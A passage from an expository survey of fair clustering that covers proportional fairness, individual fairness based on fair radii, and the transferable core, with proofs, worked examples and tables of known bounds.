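2. If there are at least n/k of them, open a centre at the junction and remove everything from there outwards.
3. If anyone remains at the end, open a centre at the root.

This works because a tree has only one route between any two points. If p is the first centre on an agent's way to the root, the agent gains nothing from a location beyond p, because it would have to pass p to get there. The same holds for a location behind some other centre, or on a different branch from p. Any agents who agree on a new location must therefore come from the same remaining part of one branch. That part had fewer than n/k agents, because otherwise it would have received its own centre.

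An exactly fair clustering may not exist if a network has loops. A very fine street grid approximates the Manhattan distance, so the lower bound of 1.4 holds for networks in general. An exactly fair clustering does exist if every junction of a connected network has exactly one agent and k is at least n/2. The centres can then be placed so that every agent has one at its own junction or a neighbouring one. A blocking coalition would need at least two agents, all at distance 0 from the same new centre, which is impossible with one agent per junction.

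If any point in space can be a centre, Greedy Capture's first centre is the middle of the smallest ball that contains n/k agents, and finding this ball is NP-hard in general. Micha and Shah show that the algorithm is still fast if the number of dimensions is fixed. In higher dimensions, a fast method for finding a nearly smallest ball yields a factor of 2 + ε for any chosen ε > 0. Considering only the agents' own positions as centres is simpler and at worst doubles the factor from 2 to 4. Deciding whether an exactly fair clustering exists is NP-hard even for points in a plane.

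### One centre and a majority

For seven years, the best known bounds for the general problem were those of Chen and colleagues, who showed that a factor of 2.414 is always achievable but a factor below 2 is not. In June 2026, Cookson and colleagues raised the lower bound to 2.1508 by studying a simpler problem with a single centre, where any majority can demand a different one (the Droop quota with k = 1).

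Their first step shows that any bad example for the Droop quota leads to an equally bad example for the Hare quota. Suppose an example has n agents and k centres, and ℓ agents are enough for a Droop coalition. The new example consists of ℓ copies of it, all very far apart, with n centres allowed in total. It has n·ℓ agents, so its Hare quota is ℓ. Because ℓ is more than n/(k + 1), there aren't enough centres to give every copy k + 1, so some copy has at most k. The ℓ agents who could block in the original example can block in that copy. With three agents, one centre and ℓ = 2, this gives two copies and three centres, which is the six-agent example.

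To search for bad examples with one centre, Cookson and colleagues draw an arrow from location x to location y if a majority would be more than α times closer to y. A location with no outgoing arrow is a fair choice. If every location has one, the arrows contain a cycle, and it is enough to study the shortest cycle and discard the locations outside it. With m locations, at most m distinct agents are needed, though some may represent more people than others.

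These cycles also give another proof of the 1 + √2 bound for one centre. Two majorities always have a member in common. So for every location c on the cycle there is an agent i who gains by a factor of more than α when the centre moves to c, and again when it moves on to the next location c′. Let i′ be the corresponding agent for c′. Since i′ gains from the move to c′, the distance from i′ to c is more than α · d(i′, c′). By the triangle inequality, it is also no longer than the route from i′ to c that passes through c′ and i, whose length is

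d(i, c) + d(i, c′) + d(i′, c′).

Agent i gains from the same move, so d(i, c′) is less than d(i, c)/α. Rearranging gives

d(i′, c′) < (α + 1)/(α(α − 1)) · d(i, c).

The fraction equals 1 at α = 1 + √2 and is smaller for larger α. Each distance around the cycle is then smaller than the one before it, which would make the starting distance smaller than itself. So no cycle can exist when α ≥ 1 + √2.

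Cycles may not get close to 2.414, because this argument looks at each step separately, while a real example must satisfy all the triangle inequalities at once. Cookson and colleagues wrote these conditions as an optimisation problem for a computer, with variables for which agents belong to which majority, how many people each agent stands for, and how far each agent is from each location. With three or four locations, a factor of 2 is always achievable. The worst case is about 2.0775 with five locations and about 2.1019 with six. They later proved these four values by hand.

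The full search became too slow beyond six locations. Cookson and colleagues then chose by hand which agents belong to which majority and had the computer find only the distances, which is much easier. An example with 37 locations and 37 agents gave a limit of 2.1508. The search does not cover every possible arrangement, so larger or better-designed examples might raise this limit.

Earlier work studied the single-centre case as the β-plurality problem. A point p is a β-plurality point if, for every other point q, at least half of the agents satisfy β · d(i, p) ≤ d(i, q). With β = 1, no majority prefers another point, and smaller values of β make the condition easier to meet. Kellerhals and Peters prove that p is a β-plurality point exactly when a clustering with p as its only centre is 1/β-proportionally fair under the Droop quota. They also show that Greedy Capture keeps its guarantees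 under the Droop quota, because it still opens at most k centres.

For one centre and a majority in the plane, with the centre allowed anywhere, the best possible β is √3/2. This corresponds to a factor of 2/√3 ≈ 1.155, the same as in the example with the two triangles. In higher dimensions, a factor of about 1.8 is always enough for one centre. For several centres, the guarantee is still Greedy Capture's factor of 2, even in the plane. Micha and Shah suspect that 2/√3 may be achievable there too, but Kellerhals and Peters could not extend the single-centre methods, which construct one specific point.

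Kellerhals and Peters also consider planners who know only how each person ranks the locations, as in an election, and not the distances. These planners can always find a clustering with a factor of 2 + √5, about 4.24, and no method that uses only rankings can guarantee less. When the distances are known, the best factor that can be guaranteed is at most 2.414.

### When agents' own locations are allowed

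The examples behind the 2.1508 bound work only if centres can't be placed at agents' locations. That may be realistic for parks, which need vacant land, but not for a citizens' panel, whose members are themselves agents. In August 2026, Cookson and colleagues proved that if centres can be placed at any agent's location, a 2-proportionally fair clustering always exists, even under the Droop quota. Its centres can all be at agents' locations.

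The proof first solves a relaxed problem in which centres can be split into pieces. The agents have equal weights that add up to 1. A group can claim a centre if its weight is more than 1/(k + 1), and δ is the smallest weight such a group can have. A fractional clustering spreads a total mass of 1 over the allowed locations, with a mass of 1/k representing one whole centre. Agent i's distance under a fractional clustering, written f(i), is the radius of the smallest ball around i that contains a mass of at least δ. If the total mass is less than δ, f(i) is a fixed number larger than every distance in the problem.

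A coalition may propose its own fractional clustering whose total mass is at most the coalition's weight. The proof needs a fractional clustering that no coalition can improve on for all its members. Scarf's theorem guarantees that one exists if the game is balanced.

To check this, take any coalitions with weights λ such that, for every agent, the weights of the coalitions containing that agent add up to one. Suppose each coalition has a fractional clustering that brings every member i within some target distance t(i). Multiply each of these clusterings by its coalition's weight λ and add them all together. This mixture must pass two tests:

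- **Its total mass is at most 1.** A coalition's clustering has no more mass than the coalition has weight. In the weighted sum, every agent counts exactly once, so the total is at most the weight of the whole population.
- **It meets every agent's target.** Each coalition that contains i contributes a mass of at least λδ within distance t(i) of i. The values of λ for these coalitions add up to one, so the mass within t(i) is at least δ.

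The whole population can therefore meet all the targets at once, and the game is balanced. The argument would fail if centres had to be whole, because a mixture may put half a centre in one place and half in another.

Splitting the centre prevents blocking for the three agents in the table at the start of this section. Suppose they share one centre and two of them are enough to block, so δ = 2/3. Placing the whole centre at any one location fails. Now put a third of the mass on each of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Every agent has a mass of 1/3 within distance 1 and 2/3 within distance 2, so f(i) = 2. Two agents could do better only by placing their mass of 2/3 at less than distance 2 from both of them, and no location is that close to two agents. For the same reason, all three would need a separate mass of 2/3 near each agent, which is 2 in total, but they have only 1.

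The last step turns the fractional clustering into whole centres. Let B(i) be the ball around agent i with radius f(i):

1. Sort the agents by f(i), smallest first.
2. Go through the list and place a centre at agent i's location if B(i) has no allowed location in common with the balls of the agents chosen so far.

The chosen balls don't overlap, and each contains a mass of at least δ, so there are at most 1/δ of them. Since δ is more than 1/(k + 1), the procedure chooses fewer than k + 1 centres. If it skips agent i, then B(i) overlaps the ball of a chosen agent j who came earlier, so f(j) is at most f(i). The two balls share a location, so j is within f(j) + f(i) ≤ 2·f(i) of i. Every agent i therefore has a centre within 2·f(i).

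Now suppose a group that meets the Droop quota could block at α = 2 by moving to a location c. Then d(i, c) < f(i) for every member i. But the group has a weight of at least δ, so it could have put a mass of δ at c and improved on the fractional clustering for all its members, which contradicts the choice of that clustering.

For the three agents, each ball of radius 2 contains two of the locations x₁, x₂ and x₃, so any two balls overlap and the procedure places a single centre, say at a₁. If we measure distances between agents by the shortest routes through the table, a₂ and a₃ are both 3 away from this centre. Their best joint alternative is x₁, which is 2 from a₂ and 1 from a₃. Switching to x₁ would reduce a₂'s distance by a factor of only 1.5, so the two agents cannot block at α = 2.

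A ChatGPT model generated this proof, including all the supporting lemmas, and Cookson and colleagues checked it and rewrote it for clarity. At first the model failed to solve the problem, even after many attempts. They then gave it the case of one centre, which it solved by rounding the solution of a linear program to a single centre. When they gave it this solution and suggested a similar strategy for any number of centres, it produced the argument that uses Scarf's theorem.

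The theorem shows that a good clustering exists but does not give a fast way to find it. Rounding is quick once the fractional clustering is known, but Scarf's theorem does not provide a way to compute one. In general, finding the outcome whose existence it guarantees is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast method for the hardest of them. For small numbers of centres, one can instead audit every possible set of agents' locations. With 300 agents and three centres there are about 4.5 million sets, which a computer can handle, but with ten centres there are more than 10¹⁸. For larger problems in general metric spaces, Greedy Capture remains the practical choice, with its weaker guarantee of 2.414.

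### The remaining gap

A factor of 2 is the best possible guarantee when agents' locations are allowed. Suppose three equally large villages are spaced 10 km apart on a ring road 30 km long, and they share one centre that a majority can move. If the centre is s km past the first village, with s at most 5, the other two villages are 10 − s and 10 + s km away. Moving the centre to the point halfway between those two villages, then s/2 km towards the nearer one, halves both distances. The same construction works for every other position on the ring.

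In June, Cookson and colleagues adapted this ring, which comes from work on the β-plurality problem, to the case where centers can be placed only at agents' locations. They spread a tenth of the population evenly around the ring to put agents everywhere on it, and used copies to meet the Hare quota. The factor approaches 2 as the number of points on the ring grows. A 2024 bachelor's thesis by Phuoc Lucky Trinh had reached the same bound with a more complicated example. Chen and colleagues' earlier bound for this case was 1.5.

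The August theorem also applies whenever centres can go anywhere, since that includes the agents' locations. It therefore improves the guarantee for the Manhattan and L∞ distances from 2.414 to 2, although Greedy Capture itself can still do worse. The bounds are now as follows:

| Distances and allowed locations | α that is always achievable | No guarantee possible below |
|---|---|---|
| Any metric space, any locations | 2.414 | 2.1508 |
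| Any metric space, agents' locations included | 2 | 2 |
| Manhattan or L∞, every point | 2 | 1.4 |
| Euclidean, every point | 2 | 1.155 |
| Line or tree, every point or junction | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show that the possible guarantee depends on which locations are allowed. If centers can't be placed at agents' locations, some populations have no 2-proportionally fair clustering. In the general case, the best factor that can be guaranteed lies between 2.1508 and 2.414. Lowering the upper bound would take a method with a better guarantee than Greedy Capture, because the example of two villages on a line shows that its factor can't be lowered.

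Organisers of a citizens' panel often want to choose members by lot and give everyone the same chance of selection, k/n. The August theorem produces one particular panel, and Cookson and colleagues see no easy way to turn it into such a lottery. Ebadian and Micha had shown that no such lottery can guarantee a factor below 2 for every panel it might draw. It is an open question whether a lottery can always achieve 2.

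## Individual fairness: a centre within each person's own neighbourhood

In a proportionally fair clustering, a person can be far from every centre as long as too few others would gain from the same new location. Individual fairness guarantees each person a centre within a distance that depends on how crowded their surroundings are.

Jung, Kannan and Lutz introduced the criterion in a paper published as *Service in Your Neighborhood* (2020). They start from what people can reasonably expect. A rural resident does not expect a hospital within a mile, but a city resident might. The k-center objective ignores this difference because it depends only on the longest trip, so it can leave a single urban hospital to serve a huge number of people. Jung and colleagues add that people in dense urban neighbourhoods, especially poor ones, are less likely to have a car.

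### The fair radius

Because a centre serves n/k people on average, Jung and colleagues argue that a person might hope to find a centre no farther away than the (n/k)-th nearest person, counting themselves as the first. The fair radius r(i) of agent i is that distance:

r(i) = the smallest r such that at least n/k agents, i included, are within distance r of i.

A clustering X is β-individually fair if

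d(i, X) ≤ β · r(i) for every agent i.

Setting β = 1 gives the exact version. Other authors use the name "individual fairness" for unrelated criteria, as Kellerhals and Peters point out.

In the example with 300 people and three parks, n/k is 100. The hundred people at 1000 each have a fair radius of 0, as do the hundred at 1001. The fifty people at 0 are within 20 of a hundred people, counting themselves, but no closer, so their fair radius is 20. The same is true of the fifty people at 20. The plan with the lowest total distance puts parks at 0, 20 and 1000.5. It is not β-individually fair for any β, because the people in the two towns are 0.5 from a park and any multiple of their fair radius is 0. The exactly fair plans are the same ones that proportional fairness accepts, with a park in each town and the third anywhere from 0 to 20.

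To audit a clustering, one divides each agent's distance to the nearest centre by the agent's fair radius, counting 0/0 as 1. The largest ratio is the smallest β for which the clustering is β-individually fair. Unlike the audit for proportional fairness, this one does not require checking locations without a centre. Finding the fair radii is the slow part, since half a million people form more than 100 billion pairs. Jung and colleagues used a data structure that finds near neighbours without comparing every pair. *A Subquadratic Time Approximation Algorithm for Individually Fair k-Center* (2024) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than n².

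### An algorithm that always achieves a factor of 2

Some populations have no exactly fair clustering, but Jung and colleagues give a simple algorithm that always achieves β = 2:

1. Compute every agent's fair radius and count all agents as unserved.
2. Open a centre at the location of the unserved agent s with the smallest fair radius.
3. Count agent i as served if d(i, s) ≤ r(i) + r(s).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no unserved agents remain.

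The proof must show that the algorithm opens at most k centres and that each centre is close enough to the agents it serves.

The algorithm opens at most k centres. The ball of radius r(s) around each centre s holds at least n/k of the n agents, by the definition of the fair radius. When the algorithm opens a centre at s′, agent s′ is still unserved, so its distance to every earlier centre s is more than r(s) + r(s′). The balls therefore don't overlap, so there can be at most k of them.

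If the algorithm counts agent i as served because of s, then d(i, s) is at most r(i) + r(s). When the algorithm chose s, s had the smallest fair radius of all the unserved agents, including i, so r(s) is at most r(i). Agent i therefore has a centre within 2·r(i).

For the 300 people, the algorithm opens parks at 1000 and 1001, where the fair radius is 0, and then a third at either 0 or 20. The result happens to be exactly fair.

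The algorithm is older than the fairness criterion. Jung and colleagues discovered that Chan, Dinitz and Gupta had used essentially the same procedure in 2006 to build sparse networks that approximately preserve distances. *Revisiting Priority k-Center* (Bajpai, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) traces it back further, to Plesník's 1987 work on a version of the k-center problem in which every point has its own radius and the aim is to minimise the largest ratio of a point's distance from its nearest centre to its radius. Individual fairness is the special case in which the radii come from the local population density. The last step in the 2026 proof by Cookson and colleagues also places centres this way, but its balls contain a share of a fractional clustering instead of n/k agents.

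For some populations, β = 2 is much worse than necessary. Suppose one person lives at a crossroads, four others live 1 km away along four different roads, and there are two centres. The quota is three people, so the four outer residents each have a fair radius of 2 km. A centre at the crossroads puts each of them within 1 km, half their fair radius. No clustering can put everyone closer than half their fair radius. Some centre must serve at least n/k people, and if the farthest of them is at distance D from it, the others are all within 2D of that person. That person's fair radius is therefore at most 2D, so D is at least half of it.

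Jung and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is always within a factor of 4 of the best β for the given population. Plesník's approach gives a factor of 2. Suppose some clustering is β-individually fair, and run the algorithm with every fair radius multiplied by β. Each ball it draws then contains a centre of that clustering. Since the balls don't overlap, there are at most k of them, and every agent ends up within 2β·r(i) of a centre.

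The basic algorithm may also stop before it has used all k centres. Jung and colleagues therefore developed a variant that counts agent i as served only if some centre s satisfies d(i, s) ≤ α·r(i), for a chosen α between 1 and 2. A smaller α gives a stronger guarantee but may require more than k centres, so they search for a low value that needs at most k. The number of centres does not always fall as α rises, so the search can miss the lowest workable value, but its result is never above 2. On address data from two American counties, the search achieved about 1.34.

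### People whom the promise barely protects

The fair radius is large wherever few people live. Take the five agents at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 again, with two centres, so that the quota is three agents. The two agents nearest to the one at 14 are at 3 and 2, so its fair radius is 12. The clustering with centres at 0.5 and 2.5 is therefore exactly individually fair, even though the agent at 14 is 11.5 away from the nearest centre.

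A single data error can also change fair radii abruptly. When the error moves one of the 300 people to −1,000,000, only 99 are left in the suburb, so the hundredth nearest person to each of them is in a town. The fair radius jumps from 20 to 1,000 for those at 0 and to 980 for those at 20. The plan with parks at −1,000,000, 1000 and 1001, which proportional fairness also allows, is then exactly individually fair.

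Bajpai and colleagues suggest putting an upper limit on the radius, so that no one's entitlement becomes meaningless. With ordinary fair radii, a factor of 2 is always achievable because every ball holds n/k people. The limit removes that guarantee, because a ball with a smaller radius may hold only one person, and there may be more isolated people than centres. The algorithm still comes within a factor of 2 of the best possible result, but that result may be poor.

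Like proportional fairness, individual fairness doesn't prevent overcrowding. It allows one centre for 10,000 people at one point and ten for 1,000 people at another. Jung and colleagues want centres to serve roughly equal numbers of people, and they had expected their criterion to help with this.

### Why no algorithm can guarantee less than 2

Jung and colleagues prove that a factor of 2 is the best possible guarantee for general distances. Their example has twelve agents and four centres, so the quota is three. The agents are at the corners of three squares that are far apart, with sides of length 1 and distance measured along the sides. Each agent and its two neighbours at distance 1 fill the quota, so the fair radius is 1. With only four centres, at least one square has at most one centre, and the agent at the opposite corner is 2 away from it.

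In the plane, where people can cut across the square, the opposite corner is only √2 away. For Euclidean distances, the example therefore rules out only guarantees below √2, while the algorithm guarantees 2. Jung and colleagues left this gap open. In the 2024 version of their paper, Kellerhals and Peters still ask whether the bound of 2 can be improved for Euclidean spaces, and nobody appears to have narrowed the gap since.

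The bound of √2 assumes that centres can go only at agents' locations. If they can go anywhere, a centre in the middle of the square is about 0.71 from every corner. Even then, exact fairness can be impossible. Take an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and put one agent at each corner and four at the midpoint of each side. Three such triangles far apart hold 45 agents, and with five centres the quota is nine. Each corner agent has eight others at the two nearest midpoints, so its fair radius is 1. At least one triangle gets at most one centre, and wherever that centre goes, some corner is at least 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 away from it.

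When the agents lie on a line, an exactly fair clustering always exists. Jung and colleagues show that placing a centre at every ⌈n/k⌉-th agent, which achieves exact proportional fairness, also achieves exact individual fairness. Any agent's nearest ⌈n/k⌉ agents, counting itself, are consecutive along the line, and any ⌈n/k⌉ consecutive agents include one with a centre.

In general, it is NP-complete to decide whether a population has an exactly individually fair clustering. Jung and colleagues prove this with the dominating set problem, which asks whether one can choose a given number of junctions in a network so that every other junction is next to a chosen one. Suppose the network has four junctions and we want to choose two. The proof turns this into a clustering problem with 24 agents and eight centres, in which every road has length 1:

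- One agent lives at each of the four junctions.
- Two dead-end roads lead from each junction, with an agent at the end of each, which adds eight agents.
- Three separate squares hold four agents each, which adds twelve.

The quota is three agents. Every agent in a square has a fair radius of 1, so each square needs two centres, leaving two for the rest of the network. Because of the dead ends, each junction agent also has a fair radius of 1 and needs a centre at its own junction or right next to it. A centre at a dead end can be moved to the junction, where it serves at least as many agents. The agents at the dead ends have a fair radius of 2, so they are satisfied whenever the agent at their junction is. An exactly fair clustering therefore exists if and only if two junctions are enough to dominate the network. The same construction works for larger networks, so a fast test for exact individual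 fairness would also solve the dominating set problem quickly.

### From one person's complaint to a coalition

A clustering violates individual fairness if even one agent has no centre within its fair radius, even when all its neighbours have centres within theirs. The neighbours determine the size of the radius, but a violation doesn't require a coalition.

Even so, the two criteria are closely related. Kellerhals and Peters prove the following for any clustering, provided that centres can go at every agent's location:

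- If it is α-proportionally fair, it is also (1 + α)-individually fair.
- If it is β-individually fair, it is also 2β-proportionally fair.
- If it is β-individually fair and centres can go only at agents' locations, it is also (1 + β)-proportionally fair.

**From proportional to individual fairness.** Suppose agent j is more than (1 + α)·r(j) from every chosen centre. At least n/k agents live within r(j) of j. For any such agent i, the triangle inequality gives

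d(i, X) ≥ d(j, X) − d(i, j) > (1 + α)·r(j) − r(j) = α·r(j) ≥ α·d(i, j).

So all these agents would be more than α times closer to a centre at j's location, and together they can block. With α = 1, anyone more than twice their fair radius from a centre can form a blocking coalition with their neighbours. Below twice the fair radius, an agent may prefer a centre at their own location while their neighbours do not.

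A β-individually fair clustering is also 2β-proportionally fair. Suppose a group of at least n/k agents considers moving to a location y, and let i be the member farthest from y, at distance D. By the triangle inequality, every member is within 2D of i, so r(i) is at most 2D and the clustering has a centre within 2βD of i. Moving to y therefore shrinks i's distance by a factor of at most 2β, so the group cannot block at α = 2β.

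When centres can go only at agents' locations, some agent is at y. The whole group is within D of that agent, whose fair radius is therefore at most D, so there is a centre within βD of y. Agent i is within D of y, and so is at most (1 + β)·D from that centre.

The implications let a result about one criterion carry over to the other. For example, Kellerhals and Peters mention methods that guarantee individual fairness while keeping the k-means cost low, and these methods therefore also guarantee proportional fairness.

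Analysing an algorithm directly can give a better individual-fairness factor than deriving one from its proportional fairness. Greedy Capture is 2.414-proportionally fair, which implies only 3.414-individual fairness, but Kellerhals and Peters show that it achieves a factor of 2. When the growing balls reach radius r(j), the ball around agent j's location holds at least n/k agents. If none of them has been served, the algorithm opens a centre at j's location. Otherwise, some agent in the ball already has an open centre within r(j), and j is within r(j) of that agent, so j has a centre within 2·r(j).

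The following table shows what is guaranteed in every metric space if centres can go at agents' locations:

| Clustering | Proportional fairness | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Capture | 2.414 | 2 |
| Jung and colleagues' algorithm | 4, or 3 if centres can go only at agents' locations | 2 |
| The clustering whose existence Cookson and colleagues prove | 2 | 3 |

Greedy Capture matches the best possible guarantee for individual fairness and comes close to the best for proportional fairness, so a planner who cares about both has little reason to use the algorithm designed for individual fairness alone. If there are too many possible locations to examine, the planner can run Greedy Capture on the agents' own locations only. Kellerhals and Peters prove that no group meeting the quota can then find a location, even one the algorithm never considered, that is more than 3 times closer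 for every member. For Euclidean space, this improves on Micha and Shah's factor of 4.

### Where the two criteria disagree

Kellerhals and Peters illustrate the difference with ten agents and four centres, so that the quota is three. Four agents live together at a distant point. The other six live on a grid with two rows and three columns, where neighbouring agents are 1 apart and people travel along the grid lines. Two of the centres are at the distant point, and the other two are at the top middle and top right of the grid. The distances from the six grid agents to their nearest centres are:

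| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent at the bottom left has two neighbours at distance 1, so its fair radius is 1. Its nearest centre is 2 away, which makes the clustering only 2-individually fair.

Yet no coalition of three can block, because no new centre would be strictly closer for three agents. A centre at the bottom left would not help either neighbour, since each would be 1 away from it and is already 1 away from a centre. A centre at the top left would help only the agent who lives there and the one at the bottom left. A centre at the bottom middle would help the agent who lives there and the one at the bottom left, but the one at the bottom right would still be 1 away from its nearest centre. The clustering is therefore exactly proportionally fair, even though the agent at the bottom left has a real grievance.

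Moving the centre from the top right to the bottom middle would put every agent on the grid within 1 of a centre. The clustering would then satisfy both criteria exactly, and the total distance would fall from 5 to 4. Proportional fairness allows a change of this kind, but only individual fairness requires it.

Individual fairness can also hold when proportional fairness fails. Suppose a sixth person lives far from the five people at the crossroads and on the four roads, and there are two centres, one at the sixth person's home and the other at the home of one of the four outer residents. The person at the crossroads is 1 km from a centre and has a fair radius of 1 km. The three remaining outer residents are 2 km from a centre and have a fair radius of 2 km. Everyone has a centre within their fair radius, but a centre at the crossroads would halve the distance for those three and reduce it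 to zero for the person who lives there. These four can block, because the quota is three.

The gap is wider if centres can go where nobody lives. Suppose the crossroads is empty, four people live 1 km out along four different roads, and the only centre is 1 km out along a fifth. Everybody is 2 km from the centre. The quota is four people, so everybody's fair radius is also 2 km and the clustering is exactly individually fair. Moving the centre to the crossroads would halve all four distances. An individually fair clustering can therefore leave everybody preferring a different set of centres, which cannot happen with an exactly proportionally fair clustering.

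Lengthening the fifth road shows that the factor of 2β cannot be improved. If the centre is 2β − 1 km from the crossroads, everyone is 2β km from the centre, which is β times their fair radius. Moving the centre to the crossroads would divide everyone's distance by 2β.

### Why agents' locations must be available

The fair radius depends only on where people live, so individual fairness can be impossible to achieve if no allowed location is near a group of people. In the version of the road example with six vacant lots, the hundred people at 1000 have a fair radius of 0, but the nearest lot is at 999.9, so no choice of parks is β-individually fair for any β. Kellerhals and Peters therefore define the criterion only for problems in which every agent's location is also an allowed location for a centre. Their proof that proportional fairness implies individual fairness and the algorithm of Jung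 and colleagues both rely on placing a centre exactly where an agent lives.

Proportional fairness doesn't need this condition, because a coalition can only demand a location that exists. With the same six lots, an exactly proportionally fair plan exists.

For parks or hospitals that need vacant land, one can keep the personal radius but require that every agent has at least one allowed location within it. Dabas, Khuller and Maiti (2026), in *Individually Fair Facility Location*, make this assumption and look for solutions that also keep costs low. Even then, there may be too few centres to satisfy everyone. Bajpai and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within a factor of 3 of the best possible result in this setting. The factor rises from 2 to 3 because the algorithm can no longer open a centre at the home of the agent it selects. Suppose agent i's ball shares an allowed location with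 the ball of a selected agent s. The centre opened for s may be on the far side of s, so agent i may have to travel up to r(i) to the shared location, r(s) to s and r(s) again to the centre. Since r(s) is no larger than r(i), the total is at most 3·r(i).

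## Stricter versions of the core: shared savings and several centres per group

Proportional fairness assumes that nobody joins a coalition unless the new centre is closer to them, and that nobody cares about any centre except the nearest. Both assumptions can be wrong, since neighbours can compensate each other and a town of 10,000 people may need more than one park. Dropping either assumption gives groups more grounds for complaint, so satisfying everyone is harder.

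### Coalitions that share their savings

If 49 people in the suburb live at 0, 51 live at 20 and the park is at 0, none of the 49 would join a coalition to move the park to 20. But if each unit of travel costs a euro, the 51 could compensate the 49 for their extra travel and still save 40 euros in total.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Group Fairness for Clustering*, let members pay each other. A clustering X is in the transferable core if there is no group S of at least n/k agents and no location y such that

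Σ d(i, y) < Σ d(i, X), where both sums run over the agents i in S.

Every clustering in the transferable core is proportionally fair, because if each member's distance falls, the total falls too. But not every proportionally fair clustering is in the transferable core. Li and colleagues show this with the example of eleven parks for a city of 10,000 people and ten small communities of 100 each. If the ten communities share one park, the planner can put it in any of them and still be proportionally fair, but the transferable core requires the location where the communities' total distance is lowest. With one centre for the whole population, the transferable core is exactly the set of k-median optima.

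The transferable core can be empty. Suppose four people live 1 km from one another, and two centres must be placed at their homes. The quota is two people. Whichever homes get the centres, the other two people are each 1 km from a centre, or 2 km in total. A centre at one of their homes would reduce the total to 1 km, so these two people block. Yet every such clustering is exactly proportionally fair, because one of the two would still be 1 km from a centre and gain nothing.

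### A larger required gain is not enough

For proportional fairness, a suitable clustering always exists if we count only coalitions whose members would all reduce their distances by a factor of more than 2.414. We can weaken the transferable core in the same way, by counting only coalitions whose total distance would shrink by more than some factor α. But no constant α guarantees a suitable clustering for every population, even on a line.

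Li and colleagues prove this using an example with one more village than centres. Suppose 21 villages lie 1 km apart along a road, each with 20 residents, and there are 20 centres. The quota is 420/20 = 21 people. At least one village has no centre less than half a kilometre away, so its residents travel at least 10 km in total. They are one person short of the quota, so they recruit somebody from the next village. If the coalition had a centre in the residents' own village, only the recruit would have to travel, a distance of 1 km, and the coalition's total distance would fall by a factor of at least 10.

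With k + 1 villages of k people each, the factor is at least k/2. The population n is k(k + 1), so this lower bound grows in proportion to √n. Proportional fairness avoids the problem because the one outsider the 20 residents need may already have a centre at home and would then refuse to join. With transfers, the residents save so much that their savings easily make up for the outsider's loss.

Li and colleagues match this √n growth rate on lines and trees. On a line, their algorithm opens a centre at every λ-th agent, where λ is either n/k or n/(k + 1), rounded up. In general metric spaces, they prove only that Greedy Capture, the algorithm that grows balls around all locations, achieves a factor of 2⌈n/k⌉ + 1. For 1,000 people and ten centres, this factor is 201, which is too weak to be useful in practice. When there is at least one centre for every two agents, a factor of 2 is always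 achievable.

### Requiring a larger group as well

Li and colleagues also consider requiring a blocking coalition to have at least γ·n/k agents for some γ ≥ 1. On lines and trees, γ = 2 guarantees a solution that no coalition can block, even if any reduction in total distance counts. Requiring larger coalitions doesn't work in general metric spaces. Suppose 100 people all live 1 km from one another and there are 50 centres, so the quota n/k is two. The 50 people without a centre at home travel 50 km in total. A new centre at one of their homes would reduce this to 49 km, so they can block even when γ = 25.

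In the example with the villages, a coalition that barely meets the quota gains a lot. In the example with 100 people, a huge coalition saves only 2%. Relaxing both requirements a little therefore deals with both examples. A clustering is in the (γ, α)-transferable core if there is no group S of at least γ·n/k agents and no location y such that

α · Σ d(i, y) < Σ d(i, X).

This is the notation of Kellerhals and Peters. Li and colleagues write α for the size factor and β for the gain factor. In the notation with γ and α, they prove that Greedy Capture always achieves a gain factor of

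α = max{4, 2/(γ − 1) + 3} for every γ > 1.

Kellerhals and Peters improve this bound to 2γ/(γ − 1) by analysing the same algorithm more closely. Li and colleagues achieve max{1, 1/(γ − 1)} on lines and trees.

| Size factor γ | Gain factor, Li and colleagues | Gain factor, Kellerhals and Peters | Gain factor on lines and trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 23 | 22 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
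| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

For γ = 2, the improved bound means that no group twice the size of the quota can reduce its total distance to less than a quarter of its current value.

When γ > 1, the condition does not protect groups that only just meet the quota. A town with exactly n/k residents could be any distance from the nearest centre without violating it. Kellerhals and Peters point out that the (γ, α)-transferable core therefore implies nothing about proportional fairness when γ > 1. But an α-proportionally fair clustering is always in the (γ, γ(α + 1)/(γ − 1))-transferable core, so a planner who wants both can start from proportional fairness.

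### One property behind three guarantees

Greedy Capture has guarantees for proportional fairness, individual fairness and the transferable core, although its inventors designed it only for proportional fairness. Kellerhals and Peters trace all three guarantees to one property, justified representation, which they take from approval voting, where each voter names the candidates they find acceptable. A committee of k members satisfies justified representation if, whenever at least n/k of the n voters approve the same candidate, at least one of those voters approves a committee member.

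To apply this to clustering, pick a distance r and suppose that every agent approves all locations within r. Metric justified representation, or mJR, requires justified representation for every r at once. In terms of distances, it means the following:

If at least n/k agents are within r of the same location, at least one of them has a centre within r.

Every exactly proportionally fair clustering satisfies mJR. If n/k agents are within r of some location and cannot block with it, at least one of them has a centre no farther away than that location, and so within r. But mJR is weaker, because it only requires one member to have a centre within r, even if that member is much closer than r to the proposed location.

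Unlike exact proportional fairness, mJR is always achievable, because Greedy Capture satisfies it. Once the algorithm's balls reach radius r, no location has n/k unserved agents within r. So if n/k agents are within r of a location, the algorithm has served at least one of them, who therefore has an open centre within r.

The guarantees of 1 + √2 for proportional fairness and 2 for individual fairness follow from mJR alone, because the proofs for Greedy Capture use no other property of the algorithm.

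To prove the bound for the transferable core, suppose a group S of at least γ·n/k agents considers a location y, and let T be the group's total distance to y. Let q be n/k rounded up, and let D be the distance from y to the q-th nearest member of S.

1. Among the q members nearest to y, mJR gives one with a centre within D. Set this member aside, bring in the next nearest member and apply mJR again, and so on until no new members are left. Each member set aside has a centre no farther away than the latest arrival is from y. Their distances to the centres therefore add up to at most T.
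2. This leaves q − 1 members. Each can go to y, from there to the first member set aside, and on to that member's centre. This costs their own distance to y plus at most 2D.
3. At least (γ − 1)·n/k members are at distance D or more from y, while fewer than n/k members need the detour. The detours of 2D therefore add at most 2T/(γ − 1).

The group's total distance to the chosen centres is at most T + T + 2T/(γ − 1), which equals 2γ/(γ − 1) times T.

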